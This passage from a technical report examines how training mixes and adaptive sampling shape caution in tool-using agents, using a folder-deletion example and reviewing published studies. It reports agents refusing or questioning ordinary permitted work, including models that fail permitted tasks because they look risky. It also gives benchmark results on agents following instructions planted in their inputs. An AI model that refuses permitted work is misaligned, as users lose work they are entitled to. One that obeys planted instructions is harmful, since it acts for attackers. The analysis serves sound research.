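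A matched benign case is a harmless scenario that resembles a hazard except for the fact that makes the hazard dangerous. For each staged live folder, the developer creates a stale twin with the same name, layout and log. If these twins replace ordinary stale folders in 20% of the mix, the log appears in about a quarter of all stale folders. The log is then less than four times as likely to appear in a live folder as in a stale one, the apparent chance that a folder with the log holds live data falls to 0.4%, and deleting is the better choice again. The twins don't correct the belief that folders without logs are safe, so some of the staged live folders must have no log.

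Mix weights are still needed when each dangerous scenario is paired with a safe twin. Pairing removes the misleading cues but leaves danger far too common in training. An agent that sees one stale twin for every live folder learns that half of such folders are live.

Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, have been trained on paired tasks like these. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) start from an ordinary task and add one avoidable hazard, such as a deceptive dialog or a phishing page. The user's goal and the test for success stay the same, and a detector checks after every action whether the agent has triggered the hazard. The agent therefore can't use the application or the type of job as a sign of danger. However, the harmless version has no added dialog, so an agent could still learn to distrust every dialog. Adding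 a genuine dialog to the harmless version would make the two versions a closer match.

### A few close matches against many generic examples

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how chat models learn the wrong cues. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful requests in a safety training set while keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one for help retrieving them legally. Before safety training, one model refused 4% of the cleaned requests. After training only on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused all of the cleaned ones. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%.

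Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples, one of about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and one of 248 examples built from the cleaned requests. The table gives the results for reinforcement learning, the closest of their three training methods to agent training.

| | Before training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
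| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| Especially difficult harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 98% | 57% |
| Harmful requests answered (JailbreakBench) | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 8% | 25% |

The contrast was even greater with supervised training, in which the model copies example answers. The model trained with generic examples refused 96% of school mathematics problems, compared with 1% for the model trained with matched examples.

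The effect of the examples seems to depend on how closely they resemble the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues rewrote the 248 examples to resemble those requests less, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60% under supervised training. The share of harmful requests answered on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%.

Matched examples also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common the harmful cases are. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, the matched examples removed 49 needless refusals per 100 harmless requests and added five harmful answers per 100 harmful ones. At the natural rate, an agent that made the same trade with folders would save an average penalty of 0.49 per folder by asking fewer needless questions, and add only 0.01 through extra deletions.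 In a test set with equal numbers of live and stale folders, the penalty added by deletions would be 20 times the penalty saved on questions.

The study is limited evidence about agents. The models answered single messages without tools, and their responses were scored only for phrases typical of refusals. An agent can also respond to danger by checking or by finding a safer route, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

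### Refusing and finishing safely

One reason to divide hazards into groups is that they call for different responses. If a clean-up job includes one folder that is still in use, the agent should usually leave that folder alone and delete the rest, but if the user asks it to destroy a colleague's work, it should stop. An agent trained only on the second kind of situation may abandon jobs it could have finished.

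Kang and colleagues separated these responses in the training data for SCOPE-RL, an agent based on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They collected 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent recognised a hazard and still completed the task safely, and 81 refusals. The agent first learned to copy these examples. Versions trained for the same number of steps on different combinations gave these results:

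| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed (OSWorld) | Harm avoided (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe completions | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three types | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals were 3% of the examples but account for most of the improvement on OS-BLIND. Replacing the safe completions with more refusals made the agent no safer, and it completed fewer ordinary tasks. OSWorld has 361 tasks, so differences of a few percentage points between versions could be chance. The drop from 49.7% to 43.2% is less likely to be chance, but each version was trained only once, so this isn't certain.

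The safety score should be read with more caution, because it counts a task as safe whenever the agent does no harm, even if the agent refuses or fails. Every instruction in OS-BLIND is harmless, so some of the 66% may be refusals of tasks that could have been completed safely. OSWorld contains only ordinary tasks. Neither benchmark measures how often the agent finishes dangerous tasks safely, which the 460 safe completions were meant to teach it to do. Their small effect on the safety score is therefore weak evidence against them.

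Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone then raised the completion rate from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of OS-BLIND tasks without harm fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%. The agent kept most of its caution through up to 100 updates that contained no staged hazards. This is encouraging for developers who want to teach the clear signs of danger first and finish on a more natural mix, but it doesn't show which shares work best within reinforcement learning, because Kang and colleagues varied only the examples that the agent copied beforehand.

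## Sampling scenarios by the agent's current failure rate

Fixed shares stay the same even when an agent improves faster on some strata than on others. A developer can instead adjust the shares based on the agent's results, so that more rollouts go to the scenarios it currently fails. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it also changes how common dangerous scenarios are during training. Some sampling rules also give most rollouts to tasks the agent can't learn anything from.

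### Four rules

The simplest rule gives each stratum a share of the samples proportional to f, the agent's failure rate in that stratum. If the agent fails 40% of the time on live folders and 10% of the time on ordinary folders, live folders get four times the share that ordinary folders get.

Another rule samples by regret, the gap between the best possible result on a scenario and the agent's own result. The best result is usually unknown, so trainers approximate regret. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained game-playing agents with a network that predicted the reward still to come, and scored each level by the average size of the prediction errors. The sampler ranked levels by this score and drew each one with probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where a small β favours the top of the list. Some draws went to levels the agent had not played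 for a long time, because their scores were out of date. The method improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that the method gives no guarantee about the agent's worst results, but that a version based more directly on regret can give one.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (*No Regrets*, 2024) multiply the success rate by the failure rate, f(1 − f), and call the product learnability. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, the success rate is the chance that a rollout is worth imitating, and the failure rate is how much the agent can still improve. The product is highest when the agent fails half the time, and zero when it always or never fails. GRPO divides a group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, so they grow only with the square root of this product, as *Restoring the Sweet Spot*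 (2026) also shows.

Worst-group reweighting, or Group DRO, trains the policy π to do as well as possible on whichever group has the highest average loss:

min over π of max over q of Σ qₛLₛ(π)

Here Lₛ is the average loss in stratum s, and q can be any set of shares. In the simplest version of the method, each update uses only the stratum with the highest loss.

### An impossible task and a wrong label

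To compare the rules, suppose the training set has four strata and each rollout counts as a success or a failure. The agent fails on 40% of live folders and 10% of ordinary stale ones. In the unsolvable stratum, the user wants 50 gigabytes freed without losing any live data, but the stale folders hold only 20. The mislabelled stratum contains stale folders with the owner's note. The agent correctly deletes them all, but the scorer wrongly lists 30% of them as live and marks those deletions as failures.

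| Rule | Live | Ordinary | Unsolvable | Mislabelled | Last two combined, once live failures fall to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 22% | 6% | 56% | 17% | 92% |
| Exact regret | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Level replay (β = 1, ignoring staleness) | 48% | 16% | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| Success × failure | 44% | 17% | 0% | 39% | 66% |
| Worst group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Worst-group reweighting performs worst because training cannot lower the loss on the unsolvable stratum. Sampling by failure rate has the same weakness to a lesser degree, and it wastes more samples as the agent improves. Exact regret gives no weight to the unsolvable stratum, because even the best agent would fail there. The level-replay row assumes one decision per rollout and an accurate prediction network, which makes the average error 2f(1 − f). Level replay therefore ranks the strata in the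 same order as the success-times-failure rule, but sampling by rank still gives the lowest-ranked stratum a share of the samples.

Rutherford and colleagues saw the same weakness in a robot-navigation simulator. Sampling by failure rate did about as well as their own method when they allowed only solvable levels, but performed poorly when they also allowed unsolvable ones. They also found that two common approximations of regret were bad at identifying levels that an agent solves only sometimes. Their sampler tests 5,000 random levels by default, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each batch from them. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success over all levels, but theirs did better on each agent's worst levels.

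Only worst-group reweighting avoids the mislabelled stratum here, and only because the unsolvable stratum has a higher loss. The other rules waste rollouts on the mislabelled stratum and, with the full penalty of 200, also teach the agent the wrong behaviour. The scorer's average penalty is 60 for deleting these folders and 1 for asking, so the agent learns to ask despite the owner's note.

A trainer can avoid much of this by computing f(1 − f) for each folder and then averaging over the stratum. As long as the agent always deletes, it fails every rollout on a mislabelled folder and succeeds in every rollout on a correctly labelled one, so f(1 − f) is zero for each folder and the stratum's score is zero. Live folders then get 73% of the mix and ordinary ones 27%, if the folders within each of those two strata are equally hard.

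Experiments with image and text classifiers confirm that wrong labels seriously harm worst-group methods. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) flipped 20% of the labels in one of three groups, and Group DRO then trained on that group alone. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, against 0.25 for a method that picks the group whose update most reduces the loss across all groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that 30% label noise cut Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Reweighting single examples has the same problem, and *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that a popular method for upweighting a model's errors mostly upweighted the mislabelled examples.

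One remedy, from *DORO* (2021), is to discard the examples with the highest losses. This would be dangerous for an agent, because its rare disasters also have the highest losses. In the enriched mix, an agent that deletes 5% of live folders does so in 1% of all rollouts, so discarding the worst 1% would remove all of those deletions. A better solution is to have a person check any scenario that the agent fails in every rollout, and to admit a staged scenario only after a reference solution has passed it.

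Counting only successes and failures also ignores how bad each failure is. If the agent deletes 1% of live folders and needlessly asks about 10% of stale ones, sampling by f(1 − f) makes live folders about a tenth of the mix, even though each deletion is as bad as 200 questions. Rutherford and colleagues designed their rule for pass-or-fail tasks. For other tasks, they suggest using the variance of the reward, which would take the penalty into account.

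### How the danger rate moves during training

With the two faulty strata removed, the sampler draws only live and ordinary folders, in proportion to the agent's current failure rate on each. At first the agent fails on 40% of live folders and 10% of ordinary ones. After some training, it fails on 2% of live folders and still fails on 10% of ordinary ones.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on live folders | 40% | 2% |
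| Failure rate on ordinary folders | 10% | 10% |
| Share of live folders in the mix | 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 | 0.02/0.12 = 0.17 |
| Odds that a folder is live | 4 | 0.2 |
| Enrichment factor, k | about 4,000 | about 200 |

The odds of danger in training fall 20-fold within one run, which changes the best action for some folders even though nothing has changed on users' machines. Suppose a safety sign is 100 times as likely on stale folders as on live ones. Early in the run, a folder with this sign has a 4% chance of being live, so the agent should ask. Late in the run the chance is 0.2%, below the threshold of 0.5%, so it should delete. The best action switches when the failure rate on live folders falls to about 5%. Two developers who stop the same run at different points could therefore get agents that treat the same folder differently.

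For ambiguous folders, the sampler and the agent also influence each other. Suppose live and stale folders named "backup_old" are separate strata, and the agent deletes a fraction d of both because it can't tell them apart. It then fails on a fraction d of the live folders and 1 − d of the stale ones, so if we sample by failure rate, a fraction d of the sampled folders are live. When that fraction is above 0.005, asking is better, so training lowers d. When it is below 0.005, deleting is better, so training raises d. The agent ends up deleting about one folder in 200, or swinging around that rate, and asking about the rest.

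Sampling by exact regret makes the agent even more cautious, because regret includes the penalties. The agent's regret is 199d on live folders and 1 − d on stale ones, so live folders make up more than 0.5% of the mix until the agent deletes only about one folder in 40,000. Sampling by success rate times failure rate gives both strata a score of d(1 − d), so half the folders are live and the agent learns to ask about every folder. Worst-group reweighting has the same effect, because live folders have the higher loss unless d is zero.

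At the natural rate the agent should delete these folders, but none of the four rules leads it to do so. The rules don't use the deployment rate, so measuring it more accurately wouldn't help. The fruit-choice experiment had a similar problem because its curriculum kept changing the hidden fruit in response to the agent's failures.

### Weights that follow the shares

Mix weights can correct this if they change along with the shares. In the example, the weight for a live folder should rise from 0.00125 to 0.006 during the run, and the weight for an ordinary folder should fall from 5.0 to 1.2. If the trainer kept using the early weights, live folders would end up with a twentieth of their natural odds. The agent would then learn to delete a folder showing a danger sign that is ten times as likely to appear on live data as on other data, even though it should ask first in deployment.

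The correct weight uses the share that applied when the sampler drew the task. Some rollouts take more than an hour, and the sampler may change the shares several times before one ends, so the trainer should store the share with each task. The sampler must also set the shares before it receives the results they will weight. Otherwise a task's weight depends on its own outcome, and the update is no longer correct on average.

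Even correct weights can make updates noisy when each scenario type's share of training depends only on its failure rate. At the start of the example, live folders make up 80% of the mix, and the second moment of the weighted update is about three times its minimum. By the end, the second moment is within 5% of the minimum. The noise would be far worse if the agent mastered ordinary folders first. With failure rates of 40% on live folders and 0.1% on ordinary ones, ordinary folders would make up 0.25% of training, and each would have a weight of about 400.

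The strata also need fixed definitions. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mathematics problems into groups by how often the model has recently solved them, so a problem changes group as the model improves. If a developer sorted folders this way, the deployment rate of each group would change throughout training, and nobody could measure it from logs. The developer can still use difficulty to choose tasks, as long as each task's weight is its probability in deployment divided by the sampler's probability of drawing it.

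### When a stratum disappears from training

Minimum shares matter more when the sampler sets each stratum's share by its failure rate, because it can then drop a stratum by chance. Suppose it estimates failure rates from the last 100 rollouts in each stratum. An agent that fails on 2% of live folders has a 13% chance of getting through 100 independent rollouts without a failure. The sampler would then stop drawing live folders. If later training on ordinary folders made the agent careless with live data, the training results would not show this.

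Developers of language-model agents disagree about what to do with tasks from which an agent currently learns nothing. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) describes MobileRL, a method for phone-operating agents that samples a task less often after two rounds of complete failure and removes it after three more. A study of search agents kept such tasks, and about 20% of its distinct queries went from producing identical rewards to mixed ones during training. Koyluoglu also mentions Echoverse, which keeps only the computer tasks that an agent solves in one to three of four attempts. That filter would discard about 92% of live folders for an agent that fails on 2% of them.

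Discarding a mathematics problem that the model always solves probably does little harm, but discarding a hazard is riskier because even a small relapse can do serious harm. Reserving at least 5% of tasks for live folders would put about 13 of them in each step of 256 tasks. If the failure rate rose back to 5%, about five of the 100 or so rollouts on those folders would fail, and the sampler could respond within a few steps.

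### Oversampling risk to improve the worst outcomes

Greenberg and colleagues combined an adaptive sampler with importance weights and a minimum share of scenarios drawn from the natural distribution. They aim to maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. By this measure, asking about "backup_old" folders is better than deleting them for any α below 40%.

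CVaR also limits the share of training that unsolvable tasks can take up. If they make up 1% of deployment, they account for at most a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes. Group DRO would train only on these tasks, however rare they were.

The usual way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst fraction α. Greenberg and colleagues identify two problems with this. It wastes most of the batch, and it can hide good strategies from the agent, because successful episodes are never among the worst. They call the second problem blindness to success. Their algorithm, CeSoR, repeats these steps:

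1. Draw the conditions for 400 episodes, usually 20% of them from the natural distribution and the rest from a sampler that favours risky conditions.
2. Give each sampled episode the mix weight for its conditions. Natural episodes have a weight of 1.
3. Run the episodes and move the sampler towards the conditions that produced the lowest rewards.
4. Update the policy on the worst episodes. At first this means all of them, and the fraction shrinks to α over the first 80% of training.

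The natural episodes keep every condition in training, so the sampler can detect if a different one becomes dangerous. They also give the cutoff for the worst fraction α of natural outcomes.

The first test was a maze with a short path past a guard post and a longer, safe one. A guard was present in 20% of episodes and deducted an average of 32 points, so the short path was better on average but much worse in the worst 5% of episodes. The standard CVaR method never learned the long path. At one stage its agent took that path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never used them. CeSoR learned the long path, but when Greenberg and colleagues removed the risky sampling, its agent took the short one. When they removed the gradual narrowing, the optimiser again ignored successful episodes.

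In the second test, the agent followed an erratic driver who braked hard with probability 0.002 at each decision. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods, mainly by keeping a safer distance. In the third test, the agent allocated servers, and demand surged in about one in 72 episodes. CeSoR made the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes 44% lower than with ordinary training and 17% lower than with the standard CVaR method. Its average cost across all episodes was only 7% higher than with ordinary training.

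In the maze, the sampler drifted back towards natural conditions once the agent had learned to avoid the guard. This is the same kind of shift as in the folder example, but here the weights offset most of it. They can't offset it all because CeSoR limits them to between 1/5 and 5. In the enriched mix, that lower limit would make "backup_old" appear to be live 7% of the time. The tests also used small networks, and simulators whose conditions the developer could set directly. Conditions are harder to set for an agent working with real software.

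### Adaptive sampling for language models

Recent methods for language models use adaptive sampling mainly to avoid wasted rollouts. Koyluoglu found that an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters got all eight answers right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of about 38,000 mathematics problems. *AceGRPO* (2026) describes the same waste in agents trained for machine-learning engineering, where tasks are soon either mastered or beyond the agent's ability.

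Koyluoglu's sampler sorts problems into nine categories according to how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each category, it estimates how much rewards vary within a group of rollouts, and it favours the categories with the most variation. The estimate for a neglected category grows more uncertain until that category is sampled again. Over 168 training runs, the best accuracy was 42.9% with this sampler and 41.6% with uniform sampling, both starting from 37.5%. On a research-agent task with graded rewards, the sampler matched uniform sampling's final score with 45% of the rollouts. It can't help with problems that the model never solves.

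Panaganti and colleagues leave the sampling unchanged and give harder groups of problems more weight in the update. Across three model sizes, their method raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by an average of 10.6% relative to standard GRPO.

Neither method corrects for the changed mix. This matters little in mathematics, because the answer to a problem doesn't depend on how often similar problems occur. The right action for a "backup_old" folder does depend on how often similar cases occur, so these results support adaptive sampling for clear hazards but not for ambiguous ones.

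*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to agent safety. Its method, FATE, runs the current agent on a set of tasks and collects the failed rollouts. The same model proposes eight corrections for each, and a checker scores them for security, usefulness, needless refusal and valid tool use. FATE discards corrections that fall below minimum scores for the last three, along with any that another correction matches or beats on every score. It first trains the agent to imitate the best remaining corrections, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. By default, FATE runs two rounds, and the second uses the updated agent's failures.

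The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on new tasks from two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests.

| | Before training | FATE |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions followed (AgentDojo) | 81.2% | 54.0% |
| User's task completed under attack (AgentDojo) | 13.2% | 39.2% |
| Needless refusals (AgentDojo) | 10.4% | 8.2% |
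| Harmful requests carried out (AgentHarm) | 71.9% | 12.5% |

These improvements are large, and the agent didn't achieve them by refusing everything. However, the 33.5% cut in successful attacks that the abstract reports "compared with strong baselines" is measured against the untrained model. An existing defence that filters the agent's tools reduced successful attacks to 55.2%, close to FATE's 54.0%, though its agent completed only 31.2% of tasks under attack. When Yin and colleagues selected corrections for security alone, the agent resisted attacks almost as well but completed only 28.6% of tasks.

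FATE effectively samples by failure rate, because a kind of task enters the training data as often as the agent fails at it. The checker partly protects against unsolvable tasks, since a failure with no acceptable correction adds nothing to the data. It does not protect against wrong labels, and Yin and colleagues warn that the agent may inherit the checker's mistakes.

They also note that the distribution of failures changes with every update. The test results suggest that, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, the agent would carry out about seven harmful requests for every needless refusal before training, and only 1.5 after two rounds. FATE has no weights to correct for this shift. Yin and colleagues did not test whether the shift changes how the agent handles ambiguous cases, and they did not compare sampling by failure with a fixed mix that used the same correction process.

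## Evidence that enriched training makes tool-using agents overcautious

An agent is overcautious when its refusing, asking or checking does more harm than it can be expected to prevent. In the folder example, an enriched mix should make an agent overcautious about folders named "backup_old", and several studies have found agents that refuse or ask too much after training. But this caution could have any of several causes, which need different fixes. The agents may have learned that danger is common, they may have learned to react to some harmless detail that their dangerous training tasks shared, or their rewards may have punished mistakes far more than delay.

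### What each cause predicts

Inflating the danger rate multiplies the odds of danger by the same factor for every folder. In the enriched mix this factor is 250, which adds 5.5 to the natural logarithm of the odds that a folder is live. The agent should therefore ask more often about every kind of ambiguous folder and treat clear cases as before.

A surface cue has a less uniform effect. An agent that has learned to link danger with the sandbox's database log may ask about any folder that contains one, even if the folder also has the owner's note, and delete live folders that have no log. Adding or removing the log changes what the agent does, even though the danger is the same.

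A lopsided reward, such as a penalty of 50,000 for deleting live data, makes the agent ask at lower probabilities of danger. Its choices then look the same as those of an agent with an inflated danger rate, because raising the penalty and raising the estimated danger rate have the same effect on the decision to ask. The two agents differ only in how they otherwise use their danger estimates, such as reporting them or deciding whether to raise an alarm.

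| | Inflated danger rate | Surface cue | Lopsided reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder named "backup_old" | Asks | Asks if the cue is present | Asks |
| Stale folder with the owner's note | Deletes | Asks if the cue is present | Deletes |
| Live folder with a recent write | Asks | May delete if the cue is absent | Asks |
| Estimated chance that "backup_old" is live | One in three | High only with the cue | One in 500 |

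Most studies report only how often agents refuse. If the tasks come in matched versions, refusal rates can reveal that an agent is reacting to a surface cue, but they can't show whether its caution comes from an inflated rate of danger in training or from a lopsided reward.

### Changing only the share of unanswerable questions

The closest thing to a direct test of the training mix is an experiment on search agents. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and varied the share of training questions that had no answer. The agent can answer and risk being wrong, or say that it doesn't have enough information. This choice resembles the one about folders, although nothing in the experiment is dangerous.

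The reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. One set of agents learned by reinforcement learning alone, and another set first learned to copy 5,000 examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The table shows how the agents then did on ordinary questions from three public collections.

| Share of unanswerable questions in training | Refused (reinforcement learning only) | Correct (reinforcement learning only) | Refused (examples first) | Correct (examples first) |
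|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

For the agents without examples, the rise in refusals is roughly what an inflated rate of unanswerable questions would produce. Assume that refusing an unanswerable question counts as correct and that the agent can't tell which questions are unanswerable. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, refusing scores better than answering only when the agent has less than an 11% chance of answering correctly if an answer exists. This limit rises to 25% at a 20% share and 43% at a 30% share. At the 30% share, an agent that also couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones would score about 0.33 by always answering, only slightly more than the 0.30 it would score by always refusing.

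The refusals also became less selective. As the share rose from 0% to 20%, refusals rose by 29 percentage points and correct answers fell by 5, so most of the added refusals replaced wrong answers. From 20% to 30%, refusals rose by another 23 points and correct answers fell by 12, so about half of the added refusals replaced correct answers, which is hardly better than refusing at random. An agent with an inflated rate should first refuse the questions it is least likely to get right, so an inflated rate explains the agent trained at 20% better than the one trained at 30%. Zhang and colleagues blame "lazy refusal", since refusing takes much less work than a search with several steps.

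The agents that began with examples barely changed, even though their training included the same share of unanswerable questions. One possible reason is that they almost never refused to begin with, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that an agent tries. Reflection AI gives an equation for this in its report on Beam. In each step of GRPO training, the log-odds of a behaviour change roughly in proportion to

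g × π(1 − π)

where π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour and g is how much better it scores than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of the group's rewards. With the same g, a behaviour that appears in 0.2% of rollouts changes about 24 times more slowly than one that appears in 5%. Reflection AI fitted the one unknown constant on a single run, and a version of the equation for rewards then predicted the gains across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

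But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Refusals rose to 24% when Zhang and colleagues instead gave agents that had started with examples a reward of 0.2 for any refusal, so these agents must sometimes have tried refusing. They may also have learned to recognise the unanswerable training questions, and so had no reason to refuse ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents ignored the unanswerable questions, but refusal rates on ordinary questions don't show whether they did.

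When 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples a model learned to copy were refusals, it refused 11%, 13% and 11% of test questions. Including refusals had an effect, but tripling their share did not increase it. Similarly, adding refusals beyond the original 81 made Kang and colleagues' computer-use agent no safer. An agent that copies examples may therefore learn a fixed tendency to refuse, whereas reinforcement learning seems more sensitive to the share.

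### Overcaution that comes from the reward

In the same study, an agent learned to refuse almost every question even when none were unanswerable. Agents trained without examples received 0.05 for refusing, one-twentieth of the reward for a correct answer. An agent that maximised its average reward would refuse only when its chance of answering correctly was below 5%, but the trained agent refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

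GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably contributed to this, because it removes the reward's scale. On questions where every attempt to answer fails, a reward of 0.05 for refusing has the same effect as a reward of 1, so the agent learns to refuse before it learns to search. A developer who saw only the refusal rate might wrongly blame the training mix.

A much larger reward for refusing does not always cause this collapse. For about 3% of the training mix of one of Beam's two teacher models, Reflection AI gave a reward of 1 for a correct factual answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance, and 0 for a wrong answer. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly level. Reflection AI had first trained the model on examples of both behaviors, two-thirds of them admissions of ignorance and the rest correct answers. It then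 chose questions on which the model's responses earned different rewards, and drew equally from five levels of difficulty, so the model kept seeing when admitting ignorance earned more than answering and when it earned less.

Beam also became overcautious in a way that had little to do with danger. Reflection AI trained it on tool-using tasks in which a simulated user sometimes left out necessary information at the start, so Beam had to ask follow-up questions. It then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations.

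An inflated rate could explain this if the agent had come to expect that users usually omit something. A simpler explanation is that questions were penalised too little in the other conversations, so the habit spread. Reflection AI added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering or refusing without good reason. Needless questions became less common. This shows that penalising questions can suppress the habit, but it doesn't prove that too small a penalty caused it, since a high enough penalty would also discourage an agent from asking if it overestimated how much users leave out.

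Kim and Kumar describe another cause of needless refusals. Their method puts a single limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. Training on the harmful prompts also changed the model's reasoning on the harmless ones and made its answers to them less helpful. This can happen without a false belief about danger or a lopsided reward.

### Five harmful tasks for every harmless one

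Beam's safety training is the clearest published case of a developer using more harmful requests than harmless ones in an agent's reinforcement learning. A safety environment made up 5% of the training mix for Beam's alignment teacher, and Reflection AI used five harmful tasks in it for every harmless one. The tasks included single requests, longer conversations, attempts to trick the model, and dangerous tool calls. A judge passed the model for refusing a harmful request or steering it in a safe direction, and for answering a harmless one.

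Reflection AI reports that refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% during reinforcement learning, relative to the model fine-tuned on examples, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. The next phase merged this model with a second teacher trained mainly for coding and reasoning. Refusal of harmful requests then fell by 4.4%, and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

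| | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 86% | 83% | 2.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% | 2.1 |
| After merging | 88.9% | 81.5% | 2.1 |

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory of how well the model separates the two kinds of request, regardless of its overall tendency to refuse, and it hardly changes. By this rough calculation, reinforcement learning made Beam more inclined to refuse everything without making it much better at recognising harm, and merging reversed much of that shift.

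An inflated danger rate would have this effect. The judge's pass-or-fail scoring did not itself favour refusal, so a lopsided reward is a less likely explanation. If the model treats the safety environment as a separate kind of task, where five in six requests are harmful, it should refuse any request whose features are more than a fifth as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If it instead learns the rate across the whole training mix, where only about 4% of tasks are harmful, it should refuse only when those features are more than about 23 times as common among harmful requests. The effect of the five-to-one ratio therefore depends on how easily the model can tell safety tasks from its other tasks.

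Reflection AI did not publish a run with a different ratio, so the ratio may not be the cause. It also dropped tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, which left a harder and less typical set. More refusal followed by more compliance appeared across its training iterations, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. But the iterations used the same recipe, so they can't show which part of it caused the pattern.

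One comparison suggests that the danger rate in the training data doesn't fully explain overcaution. In early experiments, Reflection AI increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and training recipe the same. Needless refusals fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. Since the data didn't change, many of the smaller model's needless refusals must have had more to do with how it interpreted the requests than with the danger rate. A larger model may find fewer requests ambiguous, so the learned danger rate would affect fewer of its decisions.

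### When harmless work looks dangerous

The most direct evidence concerns surface cues. Xue and colleagues showed that a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests will also refuse harmless ones that use the same phrases. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in agents by varying how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. For each harmful task, the researchers wrote three variants with the same tools and similar steps: an ordinary permitted task, a permitted task that looks risky, and a forbidden task that looks routine. They tested 17 models and agent products on 1,000 such sets of tasks.

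GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted ones. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%. Much of GPT-5.5's extra caution therefore did not make it safer on these tasks, unless the gap in completion rates reflects a difference in skill.

Lack of skill can't fully explain why models fail permitted tasks that look risky. An "uncensored" version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of these tasks, while the standard version completed 37.1%. The uncensored version's safety score on the forbidden tasks was 66.4%, down from 97.4% for the standard version. The standard model evidently had the ability to do most of the permitted tasks, but its safety training kept it from completing them.

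No single cause explains these results well. An agent that relied only on appearances would also carry out many forbidden tasks that look routine, but GPT-5.5 almost never did. An agent that merely overestimated the danger rate would complete a risky-looking task once it found clear evidence of permission. Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety measures work largely like a general caution setting. A high estimate of danger combined with a tendency to overlook evidence of permission would produce the same results.

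Particular words can also trigger caution. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) told agents about a legal order to preserve documents, worded either as a warning or as a plain statement of fact. The agents should have held back in both cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back 100% of the time with the warning and 0% with the plain statement, compared with 95% and 48% for GPT-5.4 and 43% and 14% for Gemini 3 Flash.

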